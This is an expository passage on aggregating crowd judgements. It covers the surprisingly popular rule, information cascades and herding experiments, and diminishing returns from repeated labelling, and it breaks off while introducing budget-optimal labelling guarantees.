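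Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests, and committed themselves in advance to a plan for the analysis. They separated people who scored well on a knowledge quiz from people who merely rated themselves as experts:

| Events and voters | Majority right | Confidence-weighted vote right | Surprisingly popular rule right |
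|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Same games, high scorers on the quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races, all Mechanical Turk workers | 79.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Same races, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Same races, high scorers on the quiz | 79.5% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

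The rule did best among people with tested knowledge, but its leads were small. In the basketball test, it got 6.5 more games right than the majority vote, counting ties as half. This result is also more exploratory because Rutchick and colleagues departed from their plan.

Small tests like these can miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated 50 questions answered by 30 ideal voters, the rule's advantage over a majority vote was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulations. The later tests therefore do not rule out a modest benefit in predicting events, but they give a requester little reason to expect a large one.

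The rule may also work better for some kinds of voters than for others. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the rule does worse than a majority vote when the voters are language models, and proposes an inverse version for them.

### More than two options

With three or more options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the simple rule may not give a single winner. Prelec and colleagues use a score instead. Let *f*ₖ be the share of people who vote for answer *k*, and let *g*(*i*|*k*) be the share of votes that these people predict, on average, for answer *i*. The score of answer *k* is

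$$V_k = f_k\sum_i \frac{g(i\mid k)}{g(k\mid i)}$$

and the answer with the highest score wins. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" voters predict that 1/7 of people will say "no", and "no" voters predict that 5/7 will say "yes". The score for "yes" is 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8, and the score for "no" is 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2, so "no" wins again.

For ideal voters, an answer's score is proportional to the probability that its supporters give to the correct answer. The proof therefore also assumes that people who vote for an answer think it more likely than everyone else does. Suppose A is correct and its supporters give it a probability of 40%, while supporters of B give A 45% and B 55%. B's supporters give A a higher probability than A's own supporters do, so the score wrongly picks B.

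Predicting other people's votes is harder when they rank options, because four options have 24 possible orders and few people could estimate how many others will choose each one. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) instead asked for the most common top choice or a predicted ranking, and applied the two-option rule to each pair of options. They asked 720 Mechanical Turk workers to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. The workers' own top choices were wrong about as often as random guesses, but combining them with the predictions gave a much lower error rate.

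Hosseini and colleagues chose two numbers that worked well on 15 of their 60 questions to turn the predictions into percentages. Their reported error rates appear to average over all 60, including those 15, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. Workers also took longer when making more detailed predictions, so a requester would have to weigh the benefit against the cost of buying more ordinary votes.

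*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) reports larger gains in a dataset of 1,152 workers. The dataset appears to include the same 720 people, but the other 432 ranked sets of five options. Accuracy here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. When these 432 workers gave full rankings and predicted the most common ranking, average accuracy was 0.83 with the method and 0.07 with a standard rule that gives each option points for its position.

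When workers gave only their own top choice and predicted only the top choice of others, the gain in the same comparison was much smaller, from 0.10 to 0.24. In the harder task of ordering all 36 or 50 items in a domain from such answers, the method did slightly worse than votes alone under one of the three counting rules. The largest gains are far above those in other tests of the surprisingly popular rule, and the two ranking studies share two authors, so replication by another group would be valuable.

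## Herding when workers see earlier answers

Workers who answer alone can still make the same mistakes, because they share instructions, beliefs and hard items. When workers can see earlier answers, one worker's mistake can also lead directly to the next worker's. Herding means following earlier answers instead of one's own judgement. Even careful workers with no wish to fit in have good reason to use earlier answers, because those answers are evidence about the item.

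### How an information cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. If the one person whose tip favours A chooses first, they go to A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out their own, so they go by the 51% and also pick A. The third person knows that the second would have picked A with either tip, so they learn nothing from that choice and pick A for the same reason. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

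Economists call this an information cascade. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often cascades go wrong. Their model is about whether to adopt a new behaviour, but it applies equally well to a yes-or-no item. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and each worker's private impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Workers answer one after another, see all the earlier answers but not the impressions behind them, and give the answer they think more likely. If both seem equally likely, they toss a coin.

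The first worker reports their own impression. Suppose it is "yes". If the second worker's impression is also "yes", they answer "yes". If it is "no", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second worker tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two workers have both said "yes" but the third worker's impression is "no". If the correct answer is "yes", the first worker says so 70% of the time, and the second then agrees 85% of the time (70% from a matching impression, plus half of the remaining 30%). Two "yes" answers therefore have a probability of 59.5%. If the correct answer is "no", the probability is 30% × 65%, or 19.5%. Bayes' rule gives the third worker

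$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.595\times0.3}{0.595\times0.3+0.195\times0.7} = 0.57$$

The third worker should therefore say "yes" despite having the opposite impression. The fourth worker knows that the third would have said "yes" either way, so the third answer adds no evidence, and the fourth worker also says "yes" regardless of their own impression. Everyone after that says "yes" too, and a hundred such answers are no better evidence than the first two.

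If the first two workers disagree, the third relies on their own impression and the process starts again. A cascade begins as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. Each new pair of workers starts a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. After ten workers, the chance that no cascade has begun is only 0.04%. If *p* is the accuracy of a private impression, the probability that the eventual cascade is correct is

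$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

which is 1.19/1.58, or 75.3%, when *p* is 0.7. The majority vote hardly improves after the first few workers:

| Votes per item | Majority right, workers answer alone | Majority right, workers see earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 75.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 75.3% |

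Individual workers still benefit from seeing earlier answers. In a queue of eleven, their average accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, while the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 92.2% to 75.3%. A requester who checked only individual accuracy on gold-labelled items would conclude that sharing answers had helped.

The exact figure depends on what workers do when the evidence is tied. If they go with their own impression instead of choosing at random, the second answer is more informative and the eventual cascade is right 84.5% of the time. That is about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent workers, however many people take part in the cascade.

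Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. If two workers have said "yes" and the requester then posts a hint, also 70% reliable, that favours "no", the next worker whose own impression is "no" should now say so. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with a case in which people can see the evidence behind earlier choices. In that case, new evidence keeps accumulating, and enough of it can overturn an early mistake.

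The model also assumes that nobody's private evidence is strong enough to outweigh the earlier answers. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that a wrong herd cannot last forever if some people have arbitrarily strong evidence. A birdwatcher who is certain that a photograph shows a grebe will answer "grebe" no matter how many earlier workers answered "duck". Early answers matter more when nobody can be that sure.

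### Cascades in the laboratory and online

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Six people each saw one private draw from the chosen urn, then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, earning $2 if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible. Some people stuck to their own evidence when, under the theory, they should have followed the others, but most rounds went as predicted.

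Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming. Requesters create a similar incentive if they pay or approve workers based on how often their answers match the majority's.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts looked for herding in a much larger crowd. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Showing the counts made popularity more unequal and harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw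 no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. It was still rare for the best songs to do badly or for the worst to do well.

If the people in each world had chosen independently, the eight large crowds would have produced similar rankings. Their rankings differed largely because of early downloads. But *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) points out that musical taste has no correct answer, so such an experiment cannot show whether influence made the crowd less accurate.

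A single vote can be enough to start herding. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a social news site an artificial upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. After an artificial downvote, later users largely corrected the score. The basic cascade model doesn't explain this difference because it treats upvotes and downvotes the same way. The experiment suggests that when workers rate quality, an overly generous early rating may distort the final score for longer than an overly harsh one.

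### Sequential votes on questions with right answers

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) reports the experiments closest to a labelling job. According to a European University Institute news article, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10–14 people answered 30 two-option questions in a laboratory. The questions covered art, history and geometry, and included visual comparisons such as which of two shapes was larger. In one condition, people saw how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they did not.

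On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people voted independently and in 160 of 200 when they saw earlier votes. This almost doubled the number of wrong majorities, from 21 to 40. The independent groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. Individual votes were nevertheless more accurate when people could see earlier ones, as the cascade model predicts.

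Frey and van de Rijt then repeated the experiment online with groups of up to 100. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves. In their *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Frey and van de Rijt give a model that explains the difference. Let *d* be the share of people who would get the question wrong alone, *x* the share of earlier answers that are right, and *s* the strength of social influence. The next person is right with probability

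$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d}{1-d}\,e^{\,s(1-2x)}}$$

If earlier answers split evenly, *x* is one half and the next person is right with probability 1 − *d*, the same as if they were answering alone. If one answer leads, the next person is more likely to choose it. The group settles where the next person's probability of being right equals *x*, because new answers then leave the share of correct ones unchanged.

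Suppose *s* is 3. If 80% of workers would answer correctly on their own, the share of correct answers can settle only at about 99%, so the group can recover from early wrong answers. If 60% would answer correctly on their own, the share can settle at about 96% or about 19%, depending largely on the early answers. In that case, adding workers makes the result more stable but not more accurate.

Herding can help on misleading items. A herding crowd depends mostly on its first few answers, so it behaves like a small crowd, and small crowds get misleading items right more often than large ones. On questions that most people got wrong alone, showing earlier votes raised the share of correct majorities from 9% to 30% in online groups of 100. The share did not rise in online groups of 15. In the laboratory it rose from 35.0% to 57.5%, although that difference could be due to chance.

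Five of the 30 questions in the laboratory experiment were misleading in this way. Across all 30, the majority was right in 193 of 240 cases without influence and in 183 with it. At these rates, showing earlier votes would leave the majority's accuracy unchanged only if about 30% of the items were misleading. This estimate is rough because the experiment had so few misleading questions, but most labelling jobs probably have a smaller share of them.

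### The dispute over lost diversity

The effect of influence on numerical estimates is harder to judge, because individuals can improve without improving the crowd's average. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times and earned money for being close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

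Seeing other people's estimates made the groups' estimates much less diverse but did not significantly reduce their collective error. The students also became more confident. The estimates shifted so that the correct value lay closer to the edge of the group's range, and someone who looked only at where the estimates clustered would have been more likely to miss it.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' individual estimates had become more accurate, which also gave them some reason to be more confident. In Rauhut (2011), *Reply to Farrell*, Lorenz and colleagues accepted the improvement but argued that it followed from the loss of diversity. For estimates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *x̄*, and a true value *T*,

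$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 = (\bar x-T)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The left side is the average individual error, and the right side contains the crowd's error and diversity. If diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 140. After seeing one another's answers, they revise these to 100, 110 and 120. Their average squared error falls from 700 to 167, but their mean is still 110. The true value was well inside the range of their first estimates but is at the lower edge of the revised range.

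Each side is therefore right about the quantity it measures. The experiment doesn't show that influence made the crowd's estimate worse, and the collective error even declined slightly when students saw the average. A requester who only needs the average may lose nothing from this kind of convergence, but it can mislead one who treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, as people usually do with a nine-to-one vote.

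Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that seeing other people's estimates can make a group more accurate. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40. Each person made an estimate and then revised it twice. In decentralised networks, everyone saw the average estimate of the same number of neighbours, and the group's mean moved closer to the truth. In centralised networks, everyone could see one central person's estimate, and the group moved towards it whether or not this made the group more accurate.

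The decentralised groups improved because people with more accurate estimates tended to revise less. This gave those people more influence over the group's mean without anyone having to identify them. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 60, 70 and 95, with a mean of 75. If the first two move halfway to the mean and the third does not move, the estimates become 67.5, 72.5 and 95, and the mean rises to 78.3.

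### Why the experiments disagree

Better numerical estimates do not always produce better votes, as *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) emphasises when it says that "a number is not in itself a decision". Suppose the true value is 60, and five people who estimate 20, 40, 52, 54 and 56 must vote on whether it is above 50. Their mean is 44.4, but the majority correctly votes "yes". If discussion changes their estimates to 40, 44, 49, 51 and 56, the mean improves to 48, but the majority now votes "no".

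Extreme guesses also distort averages, but not yes-or-no votes, where a wildly mistaken person counts no more than a slightly mistaken one. In the Zurich experiment, the students' mean first estimate for the number of assaults in Switzerland was 135,051, because a few guesses were enormous. The true number was 9,272, and the median guess was 4,000. Influence that pulls extreme guesses back can greatly improve an average.

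The shape of the network also matters, and the best shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks. Decentralised influence did better when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre, while centralised influence did better when a few were far too large. Centralised influence diluted those errors by giving extra weight to one person, who was unlikely to be among the extreme guessers. Taking the median of independent estimates also limits the effect of extreme guesses, and needs no social influence.

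It also matters whether people commit to an answer before seeing others' answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola's groups began with independent estimates, so everyone contributed their own knowledge, whereas later workers in a cascade never reveal theirs. Frey and van de Rijt likewise distinguish their harmful sequential votes from earlier experiments in which people first answered alone and then improved their votes.

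Herding can also affect numerical tasks if people see the consensus before they contribute to it. In a field experiment on the forecasting site Estimize, researchers restricted the information that users could see about randomly selected stocks. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that the resulting independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. The site began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

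Starting with independent answers doesn't remove every risk. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports on groups that used a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer, see others' responses and then revise. The groups could easily go wrong on questions that suggested one compelling but false answer, even when people could have worked out the correct one by logic. People who see only others' answers may learn that others disagree but not why.

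Sharing reasons could help with that. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students estimate 16 quantities, discuss each online for 90 seconds in groups of 8–10, and estimate it again. After discussion, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the students earned money for their own accuracy or for the group's. Students who answered twice without discussion did not significantly improve on any question.

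This is weaker evidence for sharing reasons than it may seem. The improvements were in individual accuracy, so convergence could account for some of them, as in Rauhut's reply to Farrell. The students also saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, and no group saw these without the discussion. The theoretical argument for sharing reasons is better, because a worker who points out the webbed feet in a photograph, instead of only voting "duck", gives others something they can check.

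*Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* concludes from computer simulations of people choosing between options that influence improves votes rather than harms them. Such simulations show that harm is not inevitable, but their results depend on assumptions about who influences whom and how strongly. Frey and van de Rijt's experiments are more direct evidence for workers who answer a two-option question one after another.

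### Showing workers vote counts or earlier drafts

A requester who plans to take a majority vote should normally hide the vote counts from each worker until that worker has answered. The same applies to less obvious signs of earlier answers, such as a pre-selected answer or a note that previous workers disagreed with the current label. If workers later discuss the item, the requester should keep their first answers separately, since these are the only ones that earlier votes could not have influenced.

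Hiding earlier answers from just the first few workers would help. Banerjee notes that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first eleven workers answer alone, later workers who see the count will mostly repeat the majority answer. The herd is then much more likely to be right, but the requester pays the later workers for answers that add little.

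On some tasks, seeing earlier work can help because workers can improve it. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Greg Little, Lydia Chilton and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk workers who started from scratch (the parallel version) with workers who saw earlier work and could build on it (the iterative version). For descriptions of 30 images, the iterative version received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the parallel one. One worker could add a detail that another had missed, and later workers could easily check it against the image.

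The benefit was less clear in the other two tasks. When workers brainstormed company names, seeing earlier suggestions raised the average rating but made the names less varied, which matters if the requester wants only the best name. When workers transcribed badly blurred text, a poor early guess could mislead later workers. It is hard to read a smudge differently after seeing someone else's guess, and the image does not clearly show that the guess is wrong.

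Editing an earlier answer can also work for numerical estimates. Mayer (2022), in *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds*, found that sequential collaboration, in which each person edits the latest version, produced estimates about as accurate as the average of separate estimates. This may be because people who know little can leave a good answer alone, while those who know more correct a bad one. A worker who has to vote yes or no cannot abstain unless the requester offers that option.

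If a task benefits from drafts, the requester can limit the damage from a bad start by splitting workers into several chains and showing them only the earlier answers in their own chain. Suppose 21 workers, whose own impressions are right 70% of the time, form three chains of seven, and the requester takes the majority of the chains' final answers. Under the cascade model, this majority is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a single chain of 21. For a simple yes-or-no label, a majority vote of 21 workers who answer alone is right 97.4% of the time, so chains are worthwhile only when workers can add something to the draft that a vote could not capture.

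## Diminishing returns from repeated labelling

When workers answer alone, each extra label usually adds less accuracy than the one before. This can happen because the majority vote is approaching 100% accuracy and few errors remain to correct. It can also happen because accuracy is approaching a limit below 100%, set by errors that workers share.

The size of the latest gain does not show whether workers' errors are independent or correlated. For workers with 80% accuracy, going from 11 votes per item to 21 raises the majority's accuracy by about one percentage point if errors are independent, and by about the same amount in the beta model with an error correlation of one sixth. However, the majority of 21 is wrong on 0.1% of items when errors are independent and on 7.9% when they are correlated.

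A redundancy curve, which plots measured accuracy against the number of labels per item, can distinguish independent errors from correlated ones. The requester collects perhaps 20 labels for each of a few hundred items with gold labels. To find the accuracy of three labels, they draw three of the 20 at random for each item, compare the majority with the gold label, and average the result over many draws. They then use the accuracy of a single label in the jury formula to calculate the accuracy expected from any larger number of labels if errors are independent.

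In the beta example, the predicted accuracy with five labels is 94.2%, but the measured accuracy would be about 88.1%. With 300 gold-labelled items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wrong gold labels can also make accuracy appear to level off as more workers label each item. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong, a crowd that is always right will score only 97%. An expert should therefore recheck the items on which a large majority disagrees with the gold label before the requester blames the crowd.

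### The prediction from simulated noise

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) uses the jury formula to calculate integrated quality, the probability that the majority label is correct. If each labeller is right 90% of the time, three labels give 97.2% and eleven give 99.97%, so eight more labels per item add less than three percentage points. At 70% accuracy, going from one label to three adds more than eight points.

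They also considered three labellers with accuracies of *p* − *d*, *p* and *p* + *d*. The majority is then right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3+(2p-1)\,d^2$$

If *p* is 70%, the best labeller alone is more accurate than the majority vote of three once *d* exceeds about nine percentage points. A requester who can identify that labeller may do better to buy one label from them than three from the group.

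The experiments in the 2008 paper could not have revealed an error floor. Sheng and colleagues took 12 existing datasets, hid the true labels, and simulated each purchased label, making it correct with a fixed probability. They explicitly assumed that a labeller's accuracy does not depend on the item. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), an extended version of the work, also states beside the formula that the labellers are independent. In the 2008 paper, Sheng and colleagues list the simulated noise as a limitation and say that real labellers will probably make correlated errors and find some items harder than others.

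### Where real curves level off

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, drew redundancy curves for 17 aggregation methods on five real datasets. For each number of answers, they sampled that many per item and averaged the results of 30 repetitions. Four of the tasks had fixed options:

| Task | Answers per item | Average worker's accuracy | Independence prediction | Majority vote with all answers | Shape of the curve |
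|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two product listings match | 3 | 79% | 89% | 89.7% | Still rising at 3 |
| Whether a tweet is positive about a company | 20 | 79% | 99.8% | 93.3% | Nearly flat after 10 |
| Relevance of a document, four options | Up to 5 | 53% | 72% | 54.2% | Generally rising |
| Adult rating of a website, four options | About 8 | 65% | 94% | 36.0% | Flat after 5 |

The predictions use the average worker's accuracy and, for the four-option tasks, assume that wrong answers are spread evenly. They are rough because the formula should use the accuracy of a randomly chosen answer, which gives more weight to workers who answer many items.

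The tweets give the clearest sign of an error floor. Accuracy rose by around 20 points over the first ten answers and only slightly over the next ten. Majority voting with 20 answers reached 93.3%, but independent errors would have given 96.7% even if a randomly chosen answer was right only 70% of the time. Six methods that estimate a confusion matrix for each worker reached 96.0%, removing about two fifths of the majority vote's errors. No method did better, so every method got at least 40 of the 1,000 tweets wrong.

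On the product listings, the majority vote was about as accurate as predicted, but overall accuracy is misleading here because about 88% of the pairs do not match. Answering "different" every time would be almost as accurate. Workers can reject a pair after spotting one difference, but must check every feature to confirm a match. The majority vote's F1 score, which combines the share of real matches it found with the share of its claimed matches that were right, was only 59%, compared with 72% for the Dawid-Skene model. A requester should therefore draw a separate curve for each true answer.

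The plateau in the website result is poor evidence that workers shared mistakes. The curve rose to its plateau, so a single answer must have been right less than 36% of the time, although the average worker was right 65% of the time. The workers who rated the most websites may have been much less accurate than the rest, or the data may contain an error.

In the fifth task, workers scored the strength of an emotion in a text on a scale from −100 to 100. The typical error (root mean square) was 28.9 for the average worker and 17.8 for the mean of all ten answers. If the ten answers had been independent and unbiased, the error of their mean would have been about 9.1. Averaging them therefore reduced the squared error only as much as averaging 2.6 such answers would have.

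Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared aggregation methods on 19 datasets that averaged between three and 39 labels per item. Majority voting had a mean accuracy of 82.0%, and the two best methods reached 83.5%, so they removed less than a tenth of its errors. Li and colleagues did not vary the number of labels within a dataset, so these averages do not show that accuracy had levelled off with additional labels on every dataset.

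Some datasets have so many labels per item that independent errors could hardly explain the majority vote's mistakes. In one, workers sorted 300 tweets about the weather into five categories, with about 20 labels per tweet. The majority vote was right on 85.3% of tweets, which leaves 44 wrong, and two more elaborate methods of combining the labels had the same accuracy. If workers had chosen the right category 60% of the time and erred independently, the majority vote of 20 labels would have been right on more than 99% of tweets. "Can't tell" was one of the categories, so some of the 44 may be ambiguous tweets rather than mistakes.

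### More labels or more items

A requester who wants labels to train a classifier, a program that learns to label new items, can spend the same money on one label for each of many items or several labels for each of a few. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) examined when the first option is better.

Suppose a program must learn who counts as a senior citizen from labelled examples, and the true rule is anyone over 65. If the program can learn only a single age threshold, a few wrong labels will barely move it, and labelling new examples near 65 is more useful than relabelling old ones. Repeated labels are more valuable for a program that can divide people into any number of age groups, because it may learn the wrong labels as if they were real exceptions.

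Lin and colleagues ran simulations with 500 labels from workers who were right 75% of the time. Logistic regression, a relatively simple classifier, did best with one label per item, while decision trees, which are more flexible, did better with several. Repeated labels helped most when workers were moderately accurate, at around 65% to 75%. Very accurate workers leave few errors to correct, and it takes many votes to correct the errors of very inaccurate workers. At 55% accuracy, for example, a majority of three is right only 57.5% of the time.

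With a large enough budget, single labels gave a better classifier than repeated labels. With decision trees and 75% accurate workers, repeated labels gave the better classifier until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. With 55% accurate workers, single labels became better at about 4,000.

These results assume that new items are free. Sheng and colleagues also simulated a case in which obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were 60% accurate. Collecting five labels per item produced a better classifier than collecting one on 11 of their 12 datasets, and the two strategies tied on the other.

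Both papers simulated independent errors, which a classifier can average out across similar items. Shared errors tend to follow features of the items, so the classifier learns them. If most workers think bicycles are not vehicles, a classifier trained on their labels will make the same mistake, no matter how many photographs the requester adds.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends spending a fixed budget on one rating per item and as many different items as possible. The team collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who judged machine translations, and simulated smaller studies by sampling from those ratings.

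The measure was stability, the probability that a repeat of the study would rank the translation systems in the same order wherever the first study found a significant difference. This suits a team that needs consistent rankings, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. If all the translators dislike a style that readers prefer, they will mark down the systems that use it in every repeat of the study.

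### Rules for when to stop

A requester who needs an accurate label for every item can still save money by buying more labels only where they are likely to change the result. Sheng and colleagues tested several ways of choosing these items. Buying more labels wherever the vote was most evenly split worked badly in the long run, because most of the budget went to a few items whose votes stayed mixed, while items whose first three labels were unanimous but wrong never received more.

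A better rule accounts for the number of labels. It treats every possible share of "yes" answers as equally likely at first, then uses the labels so far to calculate the probability that the current majority answer is really the less popular one. This probability is 31% after a two-to-one vote, 6% after a three-to-nothing vote, and practically zero after a 600–400 vote. Combining it with a classifier's uncertainty about the item worked best. With 60% accurate labels, classifiers trained this way averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item received the same number of labels.

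The same calculation is falsely reassuring when an item misleads most workers. If 100 workers split 70–30 in favour of the wrong answer, the calculated probability that workers in general would favour the other answer is below one in 10,000, so the rule stops buying labels. Adding the classifier's uncertainty may not help, because the classifier may have learned the same mistake from other items.

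The pruning policy from Liao and colleagues cancels about 35% of repeated labels and keeps more than 99.9% of majority labels. It also depends on predicting what workers will say. The policy cancels an assignment only if the item already has at least three votes, no more than 20% of them disagree with the majority, and a statistical model predicts that the next worker is likely to disagree. In the simulation on street photographs, the policy updated this model every hour and saved about 92 hours of work.

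The high rate of preserved labels is less surprising given that only 4.2% of these workers' answers differed from the majority. If that disagreement were spread evenly over the items, any three votes would give the same result as the full vote on about 99.5% of them. Still, the policy preserved more labels than cancelling the same number of assignments at random.

A policy that keeps 99.9% of the majority labels can change their accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it also keeps nearly all of the majority's mistakes.

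Agreement with a larger vote can even be the wrong goal. In the earlier example, the crowd is right 90% of the time on four fifths of items and 30% of the time on the rest. The majority of its first five votes matches the majority of all eleven on only 96.6% of items, so a test based on agreement would count stopping at five as a loss of quality. But the five-vote labels are 82.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the eleven-vote labels. Liao and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory by assuming that workers are never more likely to be wrong than right on an item. A requester can check a stopping rule without that assumption by comparing both the shortened and the full vote with gold labels.

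### When disagreement is worth measuring

Careful people disagree on some questions, and a requester may want to know how evenly they split. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each item. In two of its three parts, workers read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took these pairs from older datasets with five labels per pair, choosing those where only three of the five labels agreed.

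Suppose 62% of workers would say "follows", 25% "neither" and 13% "contradicts". "Follows" would be the most frequent answer among five randomly chosen workers about 79% of the time, so the label would depend partly on which workers took the task. With 100 workers, "follows" would almost certainly win, but the single label would not show that more than a third of people disagree with it.

More labels keep improving the estimate of that split. The standard error of the 62% figure is about 22 percentage points with five workers, 15 with ten and 5 with 100. This holds even if workers share a misunderstanding, because the aim is now to measure what people say about the item.

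Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many of the 100 labels a requester needs for this purpose. Kohli trained language models on the vote shares from different numbers of workers and tested them on other sentence pairs. One measure was how closely the model's predicted shares matched those of the 100 workers. The other was how well the model's uncertainty identified the pairs on which people disagreed. The table shows how much of the improvement from using 100 workers' vote shares, instead of a single majority label, each smaller number achieved:

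| Workers per pair | Matching the vote shares | Identifying disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first measure depends most on the share of the most popular answer, which a few workers are enough to estimate. The second also depends on how many people choose the less popular answers, which small samples estimate poorly. Kohli found the same pattern in a dataset of conversations that at least 58 people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three raters gave 90% of the improvement on the first measure and 62% on the second.

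The model chose the most popular answer 77.8% of the time when trained on vote shares and 76.9% of the time when trained on majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A requester who only wants the most popular answer therefore has little reason to buy 20 labels per pair.

Kohli's figures also come from pairs on which the first workers had disagreed, and most jobs contain many items with an obvious answer. A requester could buy five labels for every item and extend the vote to 20 or more only where those five disagree. This would miss some disputed items, because all five workers would agree about 9% of the time on an item with a 62–25–13 split.

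## What guarantees for budget-optimal labelling assume

Theorists have tried to prove how many labels a requester needs for a given accuracy, rather than measure it with a redundancy curve. Many of their results are consistency guarantees, which prove that, under stated assumptions, an aggregation method's error goes to zero as labels accumulate. In the best-known result, a requester needs about (1/*q*) log(1/*ε*) labels per item, where *q* measures the quality of the crowd and *ε* is the error rate the requester will accept. This formula implies that enough labels can make errors as rare as the requester likes, but it assumes that workers err independently.

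### The cheapest way to use an unknown crowd

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) considers a job made up of yes-or-no items. Each worker has a fixed probability *p*, unknown to the requester, of being right on any item. Workers come and go, so the requester cannot identify good workers and rehire them. Every label costs the same. The requester chooses how many workers label each item and how many items each worker gets, then matches workers to items at random.

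The quality of the crowd is the average, over workers, of

$$q = E\left[(2p-1)^2\right]$$

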